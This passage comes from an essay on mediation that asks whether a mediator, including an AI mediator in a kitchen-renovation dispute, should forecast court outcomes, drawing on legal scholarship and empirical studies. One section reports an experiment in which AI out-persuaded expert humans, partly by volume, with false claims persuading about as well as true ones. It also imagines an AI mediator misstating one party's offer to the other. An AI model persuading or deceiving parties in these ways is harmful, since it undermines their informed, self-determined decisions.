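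By the fuller standard, even a polite evaluation reduces the parties' self-determination. If the AI answers "What would be fair?" by forecasting the court's award, it has chosen the law as the measure of fairness, and the contractor and the homeowner may never ask whether they would prefer another. Evaluation threatens this choice of measure more than any other part of self-determination, and the right to refuse does little to protect it.

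### Trust after an unwelcome opinion

Kovach and Love say that a mediator's assessment "invariably favors one side over the other". Stark replies that most legal disputes have strengths and weaknesses on both sides, so a mediator can tell each party about both. The AI might say that the photographs support the complaint about the doors but that the contract gives only an estimated finish date, so each person would hear one point in their favor and one against.

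In lopsided cases, though, the parties may well see an evaluation as biased. Mediators disagree about how often this happens. Stark cites one who says that parties do not lose trust over a neutral account of their risks, and another, Marjorie Aaron, who warns that the mediator can look like an ally of the winning side. Stark argues that a mediator owes the parties impartiality, not the appearance of it. It would be partial to tell the landlord about double damages but keep the rule from the tenant, even if doing so looked tactful. Stark accepts that some people will leave as a result, and would even have mediators warn the parties beforehand that they could end up worse off after an evaluation than if they had gone straight to court.

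This answers the charge that evaluation is biased, but not the practical point that a person who has walked out can no longer settle. How serious that is depends on what they give up by leaving. The shipping company lost years and a lot of money, but it won the complete victory its own lawyer had thought possible.

### Influence without stated opinions

In *The Inevitability of the Eclectic* (2000), law professor Jeffrey Stempel argues that a ban on evaluation by mediators "borders on tautology" because its supporters define mediation as non-evaluative and then conclude that evaluation is not mediation. He prefers what he calls eclectic mediation, in which a neutral mediator helps the parties find their own terms and may also tell them what might happen in court. How much of each the mediator does should depend on the people and the dispute. He expects more evaluation in a claim for contract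 damages than in a child custody dispute.

Professional rules do not settle the matter either. Kovach and Love read the 1994 national standards as prohibiting mediators from giving professional advice, but Stark reports that the wording was a compromise meant to discourage evaluation without forbidding it. In Florida, an advisory panel had called it improper for mediators even to tell parties which legal rule applied, but in 2000 the state's supreme court approved rules that let mediators explain the law to parties who ask.

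Love and Kovach (2000), in *ADR*, replied to Stempel that mediation with an added opinion is a mixed process and should be labelled as one, so that people can choose it knowingly. This request is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal, because it lets the parties get both mediation and an opinion from the same person if they want. Welsh recounts that by then Kovach and Love had already accepted that a mediator may challenge an unrealistic proposal or suggest an idea to get the parties thinking. They still opposed a mediator announcing the likely judgment or the fair result. Love and Cooley (2005), in *The Intersection of Evaluation by Mediators and Informed Consent*, later advised mediators on how to give opinions with less harm and with the parties' consent.

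Stempel also argues that a mediator's silence can influence the decision. He imagines a divorce in which the husband talks his wife into terms far below anything a court would approve, while the mediator says nothing. The presence of a third person makes the meeting feel official, so the wife may take the silence to mean that the terms are acceptable. If she does, the mediator who kept quiet to leave the decision with her has helped her husband impose his terms.

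Mediators who give no opinions have many other ways to steer the parties. James Coben, a law professor and mediator, listed many of them in a 2000 article included in the EDNY ADR Department's *Mediation Manipulation* (2019), a set of readings for an ethics event at a New York federal court. A mediator may restate a demand for $100,000 as a request for "substantial compensation", or let an awkward silence run until somebody makes an offer. The mediator may exaggerate progress in an early caucus, and warn of deadlock in a later one even though a deal is close. At one training event, Coben heard a large share of the mediators agree that urging the parties to skip lunch was a good tactic. He also cites two tricks from another writer's list: inventing a demand to drop it later, and implying that an offer has reached the other side when it has not.

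Coben gives no figures for how common most of these tactics are, and his list runs from ordinary tact to plain lying. But he is convincing on his main point, that parties can learn little from a mediator's declared style about how much the mediator will influence them. He also noticed that an ethics code for family mediators required them to defuse manipulation by the parties but did not mention manipulation by the mediator. Florida and Minnesota forbid mediators to make certain false statements, but most of Coben's examples contain no false statement. He advises parties to arrive expecting manipulation.

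These points weaken the case for banning open evaluation, but they don't make it safe, since a mediator who states an opinion can also pressure the parties by cancelling lunch. If the homeowner reads "I'd expect an award of about $7,000", they can ask why, but they can't question a pause that the mediator has timed to make them raise their offer.

### When the mediator is an AI

The magistrate's opinion drew some of its weight from his office. An AI holds no office, but it can write a great deal very quickly, which is itself persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that was trying to win them over, and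 rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI, and compared the results with those of a control group who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
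| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of them came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with the control group. Fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised them by about 7 pence.

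The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when restricted. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

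Love worried that opinions carry more weight than they deserve, and here false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. If the AI sends both parties 300 words on defects, contract terms and likely costs, ending in a figure of $7,000, the homeowner may accept the figure partly because so much text precedes it. A shorter opinion would reduce this effect but not remove it, since the slowed AI still did as well as coached champions.

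The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This is more reassuring in politics, where people can change their minds before they vote, than in a settlement, where a homeowner who signs tonight still owes the money next year. Welsh's three days might help, but the follow-up came too late to show how much the effect fades in that time.

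A dispute between two people differs from these conversations in several ways. The AI in the experiments was instructed to move people towards a fixed position. A mediating AI should not have such an instruction, although a company that measures success by settlements might give it something similar. Nobody in the experiments argued the other side, whereas the contractor can object to every line in a shared thread. The homeowner also has money at stake and knows the kitchen well, but knowledge gave only slight protection in the experiments. The AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. A shift on a rating scale is also hard to translate into a decision to sign, though 48% of those who first opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

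Persuasion also differs from deference, which means accepting a conclusion because of who gave it. These experiments cannot measure deference to AI, because people did not know whether they were talking to one. To test it directly, researchers would give parties the same mistaken forecast, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a lawyer. They would leave out the reasons for half of each group, then count how many parties settled on the basis of the forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues do cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive, so knowing that the mediator is a machine may offer the parties little protection.

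In other respects an AI is easier to resist than the mediator the Allens faced. The homeowner can close the window, eat lunch and ask a friend without seeing anyone look disappointed. An AI pushing for a settlement could repeat "zero chance" 40 times, but both parties could notice the repetition. Private channels allow the tricks on Coben's list, but the AI's side of the conversation stays in writing. If the AI tells the contractor that the homeowner won't go above $6,500 when the homeowner has just offered $7,500, anyone with access to both channels can find the lie.

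## Does evaluation produce more settlements, and better ones?

The usual reason for a mediator to give an opinion, even when the decision is left entirely to the parties, is that a neutral forecast may correct the overconfidence that Stark describes and bring them close enough together to settle. The settlement could still leave one of them worse off than a trial would have.

### How a forecast opens a settlement zone

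Suppose a court will award the contractor either the full $10,000 or nothing, and a hearing will cost each party $1,500 whoever wins. The contractor sees an 80% chance of winning, which is worth $8,000 on average, or $6,500 after costs, so they will not settle for less than $6,500. The homeowner thinks the contractor has only a 40% chance, so they expect to lose $4,000 on average and pay $1,500 in costs, and will offer at most $5,500. No settlement is acceptable to both, so they go to court and spend $3,000 between them.

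Whether a settlement zone exists depends on how far apart the two forecasts are and on what a trial costs. If the contractor puts the chance at *p* and the homeowner puts it at *q*, they can find a figure that both accept only when

(*p* − *q*) × $10,000 ≤ $3,000

These two people could disagree by up to 30 percentage points and still settle, but they are 40 points apart.

Now an AI tells both of them that the contractor's chance of winning is 60%, and each moves halfway towards that estimate. The contractor comes down to 70% and will accept as little as $5,500. The homeowner goes up to 50% and will pay as much as $6,500. The settlement zone now runs from $5,500 to $6,500, and if they split the difference they settle at $6,000.

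The forecast would have been just as likely to produce a settlement if it had been wrong. Suppose the contractor has an 80% chance of winning, but the AI forecasts 40%. The homeowner already believed 40%, so their estimate doesn't change, while the contractor comes down to 60% and will accept $4,500. They settle at about $5,000. The contractor could have expected $6,500 from court after costs, so the AI's mistake costs the contractor $1,500. The homeowner, who would have lost $9,500 on average in court, is $4,500 better off. The settlement still saves the two of them $3,000 in costs, but the homeowner gets all of it and another $1,500 from the contractor.

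| The AI's estimate of the contractor's chance | Least the contractor accepts | Most the homeowner pays | Middle of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate | $6,500 | $5,500 | No zone |
| 40% | $4,500 | $5,500 | $5,000 |
| 60% | $5,500 | $6,500 | $6,000 |
| 80% | $6,500 | $7,500 | $7,000 |

Each estimate in the table creates a zone exactly $1,000 wide, because two people who each move halfway towards the same number halve the distance between them, whatever the number is. Accuracy affects only where the zone lies, and every ten points of error shift its middle by $500. So a high settlement rate is not evidence that a mediator forecasts well. Settling also hides forecasting errors, because no court then decides the case. The shipping company Kovach and Love describe could prove the magistrate wrong only because it refused to settle and went on to win.

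Underrating contractors is a more serious fault in an AI than in one human mediator, because the AI may handle many more disputes. The fault would lower the settlement in every kitchen dispute the AI handled, and a company that tracked only the settlement rate would not notice.

Real people don't all move halfway toward the AI's estimate. If the AI says 60% and only the contractor believes it, the settlement zone shrinks to a single figure, $5,500. An estimate can also push the parties further apart, as the magistrate's seems to have done with the shipping company and the union. If the AI says 90%, the contractor may go from 80% to 85% while the homeowner dismisses the estimate and stays at 40%, which leaves them 45 points apart instead of 40.

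### Why both parties expect to win

The calculation assumes that both people are too optimistic and that something can correct them. Experiments support the first assumption well and the second to some extent.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review by Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), uses the term self-serving bias for people's tendency to judge what is fair in their own favour. They trace it to each side giving more weight to the facts that help it. The bias also appears outside lawsuits. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites an older finding that married people overestimate their own share of chores such as cleaning and shopping, which may be part of the problem for the couple arguing over the dishes. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) ran a bargaining experiment in which failure to agree started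 a strike that cost both sides money. They found that the more biased the two negotiators' ideas of fairness were, the longer their strike lasted.

Several of the legal experiments used the same invented lawsuit, in which a motorcycle and a car collided and the plaintiff is suing for $100,000. Researchers randomly assigned people to be plaintiff or defendant, gave both the same 27 pages of evidence, and asked each to predict what a judge awarded after reading the same material. Neither side had private information, so they had no good reason to disagree systematically. Yet plaintiffs in the early experiments predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did, and pairs whose predictions were far apart were more likely to have a costly dispute. In another version, people read the evidence before learning which side they were on. They showed no self-serving bias and settled more easily,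 which is strong evidence that the bias was causing the disputes.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same lawsuit to test a remedy. Ninety-eight business students negotiated in 49 pairs for up to 30 minutes, and every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. Their results counted towards their grades. Before the talks, the students in 23 of the pairs read that litigants often overlook the weak points of their case and are then surprised by the judge, and each student wrote down the weaknesses in their own case. The other 26 pairs went straight to the negotiation.

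Ninety-six percent of the pairs who had listed their weaknesses settled, compared with 65% of the others. They also settled sooner, and the average legal bill per pair fell from about $27,300 to about $13,500. The average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676. Across the whole experiment, predictions differed by about $6,600 in pairs who settled and about $41,800 in pairs who didn't, which roughly fits the kitchen calculation.

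The students in this experiment received no forecast and no opinion on their evidence, and they did not show their lists to the other side. The exercise was a written form of reality testing, and it worked without relying on a mediator to judge the case correctly. An AI could ask the contractor and the homeowner to do the same in private before it commented on the merits, though the homeowner might be less candid about the state of the doors than a student would be about an imaginary collision.

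Warning people about the bias is not enough. When the researchers tried this earlier, it changed neither the predictions nor the settlement rate, because people expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. If the AI told both parties that most litigants are overconfident, the contractor would probably assume the warning applied to the homeowner.

Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that students are inexperienced, and that real litigants have other reasons to hold out, such as wanting to set a precedent. They cite evidence that trial lawyers and professional negotiators may share the bias, so experience may not remove it. They report how close the two predictions came to each other, but not how close either came to the judge's actual award of $30,560. This matters for the quality of a settlement because two people can agree on a forecast that is wrong.

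### What 47 studies of mediators found

For real disputes, the broadest collection of evidence comes from an American Bar Association task force. *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) covers 47 studies, selected from 91 articles and reports, that measured whether something a mediator did affected a result, such as settlement or the parties' satisfaction. Thirty-nine studies covered only mediation, and the rest included related procedures such as judges' settlement conferences. The disputes ranged from divorces and small claims to strikes and medical malpractice, and five studies used simulated disputes. The parties met in person in all 47 studies, so applying the results to an AI in a shared thread requires some guesswork.

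The task force could not assess every study's methods in detail and gave all the studies equal weight, so a small study with no significance tests counts as much as a large, careful one. It sorted mediators' actions into categories, and its tables list the studies that found an increase, a decrease or no effect on settlement and related results, such as later court motions. A study with mixed findings appears in more than one column.

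| What the mediator did | Decrease or other negative effect | No effect | Increase or other positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave evaluations or opinions | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Recommended a particular settlement | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggested possible options | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Pressed the parties | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Asked the parties for their own solutions | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The 21 entries for evaluations and opinions come from 16 studies. Researchers most often found that giving an opinion made no difference to settlement, but studies with few cases can miss real effects. Eight studies found an increase in settlement and only one found a decrease, whereas chance alone should produce about equal numbers of each. This imbalance is a little weaker than it looks because two of the eight studies share some of their cases. Most likely, evaluations sometimes help parties settle and seldom prevent it.

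Few of these studies can show that the mediator caused the result, because mediators decide what to do after seeing the parties, and parties sometimes choose mediators for their style. If mediators give opinions mainly when talks are stuck, opinions will look useless even when they help, because those cases are harder to settle. If they wait until the parties have nearly agreed, opinions will look more effective than they are. One study in the review found fewer settlements when community mediators pressed harder, but its researchers suspected that stubborn parties had caused both the pressure and the failures.

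A controlled experiment would assign disputes at random to mediation with or without an evaluation and keep everything else the same. Wissler doubts that a human mediator could follow a script whatever the parties said and still conduct a meaningful mediation. An AI could come much closer to doing both. A developer could run the same system in thousands of disputes, let it give forecasts in half of them, and check a year later how the parties were doing.

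Results vary a great deal. In ordinary civil cases, two overlapping studies by Wall and colleagues found the most settlements when mediators analysed both sides' strengths and weaknesses, fewer when they pressed the parties, and the fewest when they stayed neutral. Hensler found that when mediators told parties what a case was worth, settlement became more likely in one court, less likely in another, and did not change in two others. In medical malpractice cases, mediators' opinions on the merits made no difference to settlement, but settlement was more likely when the mediator explored the worst that could happen. This also supports asking people to look at their own risks.

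The subject of the dispute may explain some of this variation. In a 1985 study of labour disputes, Hiltrop found that discussing the strengths and weaknesses of the parties' positions was associated with more settlements in disputes over pay and fewer in disputes over other issues. The settlement-zone calculation gives a possible reason. A forecast can close a gap between two sums of money, but it doesn't help a homeowner who wants the contractor to admit to lying about the cabinets, and it may make the contractor more determined to refuse. This is a single study of unions and employers, so it is only weak evidence about disputes between homeowners and contractors.

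Hostility between the parties may matter too. Lim and Carnevale's 1990 study covered many kinds of dispute, nearly half of them about labour. It found no overall link between settlement and a style of mediation that included suggesting particular terms, compromises and trade-offs. But this style was associated with better results on a broad measure of settlement when hostility was high, and with worse results when it was low. Perhaps people who can still talk to each other find better terms than the mediator would, while people who cannot talk need someone else to propose terms. The study found the same reversal for pressing.

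In another labour study, Hiltrop found in 1989 that suggesting solutions went with more settlements when hostility was low and fewer when it was high, the opposite of what Lim and Carnevale found. Lim and Carnevale's measure of hostility also included distrust and a lack of interest in settling, but that hardly explains the opposite results, because Hiltrop found that suggestions also did worse when the parties had little wish to settle. Until someone resolves this conflict, an AI can't rely on either study to decide when to evaluate based on the hostility in a thread.

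*How Do Mediator Actions Affect Mediation Outcomes?* (Wissler and Weiner, 2017), a short summary of the review written for mediators, concludes that none of the categories of mediator actions has a consistent effect. It advises mediators to be wary of anyone who says that "the research" shows a technique to be best practice. This warning applies equally to those who want to ban evaluation and those who promote it.

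### A proposed figure

Klerman and Klerman (2015), in *Inside the Caucus*, analysed the notes that one of them, Lisa Klerman, kept while mediating more than 400 employment disputes, such as claims of discrimination or unfair dismissal. Over 94% of the cases settled. In almost 90% of them she made a mediator's proposal, naming terms she thought both sides would accept, and each side answered in confidence. More than 99% of those with a proposal settled.

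Those numbers partly reflect which cases received a proposal, so they do not show that making one nearly guarantees a deal. Klerman made a proposal when she thought the parties had reached an impasse or that a proposal could bridge the remaining gap. As Wissler notes, she held back when they seemed able to settle on their own or were still very far apart. Cases with little hope of settlement were therefore mostly left out of the group in which 99% settled. The published figures imply that roughly half of the cases without a proposal settled, but that group makes a poor comparison because it mixes the easiest disputes with the hardest. Klerman and Klerman warn that other mediators might get different results and that an author who studies her own work may be biased.

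A mediator's proposal also solves a different problem from a forecast. Suppose the contractor would accept as little as $6,500 and the homeowner would pay up to $7,500, but each conceals this in the hope of a better deal. Any price in that range would be acceptable to both, and the AI only needs to help them find one. Without saying who would win in court, it could propose $7,000 and ask each of them for a private yes or no. If the homeowner says yes and the contractor says no, the contractor doesn't have to learn that the homeowner was willing to pay that much.

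If the contractor will take no less than $6,500 and the homeowner will pay no more than $5,500, no proposed sum can succeed until one of them changes their mind. A forecast can help only in this situation, and only if the parties believe it. An AI that has spoken privately with both may know whether their limits overlap and, if they do, could propose a figure instead of giving an opinion on the merits.

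A mediator can also propose a settlement too early. In *Caucus with Care*, Swaab and Brett (2007) studied private meetings that mediators held with each party before the mediation. Meetings that built trust helped most. When mediators used them to push a settlement proposal, the parties were no more likely to settle and had more conflict afterwards. Klerman, by contrast, proposed terms after she had learned from rounds of offers roughly what each side would accept.

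### Asking the parties for solutions

Mediators can help people settle without changing what they expect from a court. In the original deadlock, the contractor needs $6,500 and the homeowner will pay up to $5,500. The AI asks both what else would help, and the homeowner mentions the doors. Rehanging them would cost the contractor $300 and be worth $1,500 to the homeowner. With that work included, the contractor needs $6,800 and the homeowner will pay up to $7,000. They can settle at $6,900 even though they still disagree completely about who would win.

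This approach has a better record than evaluation in the task force's review: four studies found a benefit and none found harm. One of them examined community mediation and also measured whether agreements achieved what the parties wanted. When mediators challenged the parties to come up with ideas or solve problems, the parties were more likely to settle and jointly achieved more of their goals. When mediators pressed for agreement, the parties did worse on both measures. The review reports nothing about merits evaluations that comes as close to testing whether settlements were better.

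There are only five studies, though, and the category names are imprecise. The same community study found that parties also did better when mediators suggested new ideas of their own, which the task force counted as asking the parties for solutions. Another of the four studies that found a benefit reported no significance tests. The other two come from Maryland, where researchers watched mediators at work instead of relying on what the mediators remembered.

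### The Maryland study

The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016) covers 116 cases in four parts of the state. People who came to court for trials over matters such as small claims or rent could first try to settle with a volunteer's help. The study includes 269 participants, including friends and relatives who came for support. Sessions averaged a little under an hour, and 49% of the cases ended in agreement.

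Observers sat in on each session and sorted what people said into categories, such as asking for a solution, naming a feeling or predicting what the court would do. They had trained until they agreed at least 80% of the time. The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding behaviours that often occur together, to group the mediators' remarks into three strategies: asking the parties for solutions, reflecting their feelings and interests, and offering opinions and solutions. A mediator could use all three in one session.

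Participants filled in questionnaires before and after the session. The researchers telephoned them about three to six months later and reached 114 people, or 42%. Twelve months after the court date, they checked the records to see whether anyone had returned to court to enforce the result. When analysing the results, they allowed for differences between cases, such as earlier calls to the police and how the parties behaved towards each other.

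| | Agreement that day | Reports after the session | Reports three to six months later | Return to court within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More asking for solutions | More likely | Better mutual understanding, less pressure from the mediator | More people had changed their approach to conflict | Less likely |
| More opinions and solutions from the mediator | No clear link | No clear link | Less satisfaction with the result, and fewer people had changed their approach | No clear link |
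| More time in caucus | No clear link | More pressure and less satisfaction | Less consideration for the other person | More likely |

In these results, mediators' opinions did no apparent harm on the day, but people whose mediators had offered more of them were later less likely to say that the outcome was working or that they would recommend the process. How fair people find an evaluation is a separate question, but a settlement they regret within months is hardly a success. The results on caucuses, or private meetings with one side, should also worry anyone designing an AI that talks to each side privately, although caucuses took up only 8% of the average session and may have been as much a sign of trouble as a cause of it.

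The finding about opinions is weaker evidence against evaluation than it appears, because the researchers' measure of opinions covered much more than views on the merits. They counted it as an opinion when a mediator described a personal experience, commented on the mediation process, praised both parties or finished somebody's sentence. Predictions about court and assessments of the evidence were in a separate category, which contributed only modestly to the combined score and was left out of the score used for the same-day questionnaires.

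The long-term score for "offering opinions and solutions" also rose when a mediator asked the parties for fewer solutions, so a mediator could score higher than a colleague without giving more opinions. People may therefore have been unhappy months later because nobody had asked what they wanted, rather than because somebody had told them what a court would do.

The study also combines results from volunteers who ran mediations and volunteers who ran settlement conferences. When researchers telephoned months later, they asked about the outcome of the mediation, settlement conference or trial, so people whose talks had failed could have been giving their opinion of the judge's decision. The researchers controlled for whether the parties had reached an agreement, but those answers would still be about the decision rather than the mediator.

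The researchers also did not assign the mediators' strategies at random. A mediator may offer more opinions to people who are already struggling to find a solution, and those people may be less satisfied later whatever the mediator does. The researchers tried to adjust for this, but they could do so only for things they had measured. They recorded what mediators did but not how well they did it, so careful and careless forecasts counted the same.

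Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers compared the opinions score with 18 outcomes and found a significant link with two. At the usual threshold, one such link would probably appear by chance. The link with satisfaction only just reached that threshold, while the link with people's approach to conflict was clearer. Each link is based on data from fewer than 100 people.

The finding of no effect on settlement is similarly uncertain. The study's margin of error is wide enough that a one-point rise in the opinions score could have doubled the odds of agreement or cut them by more than half. The Administrative Office of the Courts acknowledges that a larger sample might reveal links this one missed.

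The link between asking for solutions and reaching agreement is partly built into the measure. Observers raised a mediator's score on that strategy whenever the mediator summarised an agreement the parties had made or handed them the written terms, and mediators mostly do those things in cases that are settling. The companion Maryland study of child custody cases also counted summaries of agreements as part of the strategy. The link between asking for solutions and fewer returns to court is harder to dismiss, because the researchers controlled for whether cases had settled.

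The Administrative Office of the Courts recommends that mediators ask for the parties' solutions and hold back their own opinions. Asking for solutions is reasonable advice, since the other studies of it mostly agree and none found that it did harm. Holding back opinions may also be right for the mediators in the study, who worked in a programme built on facilitative and transformative methods, but this advice goes well beyond the evidence. The study's score counts finishing someone's sentence as an opinion, so it can't be used to decide whether an AI should forecast an award of $7,000.

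## How evaluation affects the parties' sense of fairness

Two homeowners could both settle at $7,000, one believing that the AI had treated them fairly and the other that it had pushed them into the deal. Procedural justice is psychologists' term for how fair a process seems to the people in it, as distinct from whether the result was fair or favored them. A mediator who evaluates often has to give one party bad news, and if Kovach and Love are right, that party will hold it against the mediator.

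### Voice, attention and respect

In *Just Negotiation*, Hollander-Blumoff traces the research to studies John Thibaut and Laurens Walker published in 1975. They found that people were more satisfied with a way of resolving disputes when they thought the process was fair, whether or not they liked the result. People also wanted to keep much of the control over the process, even when someone else would decide the outcome. During the 1980s and 1990s, Allan Lind, Tom Tyler and other psychologists found similar effects in courts, arbitration, mediation, encounters with the police, workplaces and families. People who think a process is fair are more willing to accept its outcome and stick to it.

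Most of this research concerns third parties who decide disputes, which mediators do not do. Welsh (2001) argues in *Making Deals in Court-Connected Mediation* that it also applies to court mediation. Parties want to tell their story in their own way, to feel that the mediator has considered it and is trying to be fair, and to be treated with respect. Welsh says they care about this because having a say lets them influence the result, and because respectful treatment by someone who represents the courts signals that society values them.

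If people want a say because it may change the result, an AI can satisfy them as well as a human can, as long as what they write affects what it does next. But an AI supplied by a software company may offer little to people who want a sign of their standing in society. If a court sent small claims to an AI and large ones to its judges, people with small claims might even feel that they did not matter.

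Nothing on Welsh's list rules out giving an opinion, and Welsh concludes that evaluation need not conflict with procedural justice. Whether it does probably depends largely on what happens before the evaluation. If the AI forecasts an award before the homeowner has described the doors, the homeowner has had no say. Giving the same forecast an hour later, with a sentence about the doors, could show that the AI had taken in what the homeowner wrote.

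### The Ohio civil cases

The most detailed evidence on how parties react comes from nine Ohio courts. In *Court-Connected Mediation in General Civil Cases*, Wissler analysed questionnaires from about 2,500 parties, and from their lawyers and mediators, in some 1,700 cases between 1992 and 2000. More than half of the cases were about car accidents. The mediators were lawyers, and the parties almost always had lawyers with them. Most people filled in the questionnaire before leaving the courthouse.

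The study is valuable because it measured merits evaluations and settlement recommendations separately. The table gives the correlation between each act and people's reactions. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and researchers usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. The figures for pressure come only from courts in a pilot programme, because the other courts did not ask about pressure.

| What the mediator did | Parties felt pressure from the mediator to settle | Parties found the process fair | Lawyers found the process fair |
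|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated the merits | No clear link | More (0.10) | No clear link |
| Recommended a particular settlement | More (0.25) | Less (0.08) | No clear link |
| Suggested possible options | Slightly more (0.04) | No clear link | More (0.16) |
| Kept their views to themselves | Less (0.07) | No clear link | No clear link |
| Helped the parties assess the merits themselves | No data | No data | More (0.12) |

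Parties therefore seem to mind being told what they should accept more than being told how strong their case is. Parties whose mediators kept their views to themselves felt less pressure but did not find the process any fairer, so the results also give little support to the idea that withholding an opinion makes a mediator seem fairer.

The links with fairness are weak, however. Whether the mediator evaluated the merits accounts for about 1% of the variation in how fair parties found the process. The link between recommendations and pressure is stronger, at about 6%. In one court, parties rated the process as less fair when the mediator evaluated the merits, while in another they rated it as much fairer. Parties' previous experience of mediation and how well their lawyers had prepared them for it were both more strongly linked to fairness than anything in the table.

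Wissler offers a partial explanation for why an evaluation might make a process seem fairer. Earlier analyses of some of the same courts had found that parties whose mediators evaluated the merits also felt that they had more chance to give their views and more influence on the outcome. They thought that the mediator understood them better, respected them more and was more impartial. These perceptions are very close to Welsh's list. If a mediator says that the photographs support the complaint about the doors, the parties can tell that the mediator has looked at them, but they can only guess what a silent mediator has noticed.

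This result has other possible explanations. The parties reported both what the mediator did and how fair it was, so people who liked their mediator may have given favourable answers throughout. Some may have ticked "evaluated the merits" when the mediator had only asked them hard questions. Mediators in the pilot courts said they helped parties assess the case 89% of the time but evaluated it for them only 31% of the time.

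The figures also combine parties whose case the mediator praised with those whose case was criticised. Kovach and Love's prediction is about the second group. In their example, the union was pleased and the shipping company was disgusted, but their average satisfaction might have looked quite good. The Ohio results make it unlikely that evaluation offends most people, but it could still leave those it criticises unhappy. A study could test this by recording which party each opinion favoured and reporting the two groups separately.

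Parties who talked more found the process fairer but felt more pressure to settle, while those whose lawyers talked more felt less pressure. Wissler suggests that mediators may direct their reality testing at whoever is talking. If so, the contractor and the homeowner would get all of it, since neither has a lawyer in the thread.

Lawyers were happier with mediation than their clients were. Among lawyers, 89% called the process very fair, compared with 72% of parties. Only 55% of parties said they were satisfied with their experience. Wissler wonders whether some parties had expected the mediator to decide the case and declare who was "right". Lawyers had been through mediation more often and would have known not to expect this.

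### Divorce cases and broader measures of evaluation

Results for family disputes were less consistent. An earlier study, *Trapping the Data* (Wissler, 1999), used questionnaires from 789 cases in Maine and 154 in Ohio. In the Maine cases, parties who didn't settle found the process less fair if the mediator had recommended particular terms, but parties who settled found it equally fair with or without a recommendation. In the Ohio divorce cases, recommendations weren't linked to fairness or to any other reaction in the questionnaire, though a sample that small could easily miss an effect of the size found in the civil cases.

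The Maine result may mean that people forgive a recommendation if the talks succeed. Someone who goes home without an agreement, after they or their former spouse refused the mediator's terms, may remember mainly that the mediator took a side. The results for suggesting options showed a similar split. Couples who settled were more likely to call mediation fair, and to say that they understood each other's views better, if their mediators had suggested options. Suggestions made no difference among couples who did not settle.

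Two other studies that appear to count against evaluation measured something broader than an evaluation of the merits. Wissler's 2017 review describes both in detail. Wall and colleagues (2011) compared parties' overall satisfaction under three mediation styles in ordinary civil cases. Parties with "neutral" mediators were the most satisfied, followed by those with "evaluative" mediators and then those with "pressing" mediators. The evaluative style included opinions about what the parties should do as well as a balanced analysis of both sides' cases. The statistical test compared the neutral style with the other two combined, so the lower satisfaction could be due entirely to pressing.

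The evaluative style produced the most settlements in this research, so a style can do best by the court's measure without satisfying the parties most. Wall and colleagues also found that parties were less satisfied when the mediator criticised the other party. An AI that criticised the contractor to win over the homeowner might please neither of them.

Alberts and colleagues (2005) studied smaller civil cases and found that parties thought both the process and the mediator less fair when the mediator was more "evaluative". Their satisfaction did not change, and the fairness result held for plaintiffs alone but not for defendants alone. The scale measured whether the mediator wanted the parties to accept a particular settlement, had definite ideas about how the case should end, tried to make them see things the mediator's way, expressed opinions and suggested ways to settle. Most of these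 items describe recommending or pressing, so the finding is consistent with the Ohio civil cases, where a recommendation also made the process seem less fair. It gives no reason to think that parties resent a mediator's view on the strength of their evidence.

In a study of community mediation by Charkoudian and Wayne (2010), parties felt less able to express themselves and less understood when mediators were more "directive", the opposite of what Wissler found for merits evaluation in Ohio. Directive mediators expressed opinions, but they also promoted their own solutions and told people how to behave. Perhaps parties take an opinion about the evidence as a sign that the mediator has listened, and an opinion that comes with instructions as a sign that the mediator has stopped listening, but none of these studies tested that directly.

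Mediation without any evaluation can also be judged favourably. The United States Postal Service based REDRESS, its mediation programme for discrimination complaints, on Bush and Folger's transformative model. It aimed to improve the working atmosphere and employees' skill in handling conflict more than to settle claims. Participation was voluntary, and employees kept their right to pursue a complaint in the usual way. *Dispute System Design and Justice in Employment Dispute Resolution* (Bingham, Hallberlin and colleagues, 2009) drew on a 12-year evaluation of the programme and concluded that a well-designed mediation programme can provide meaningful justice at work. Hallberlin had managed REDRESS, so she was partly assessing her own work.

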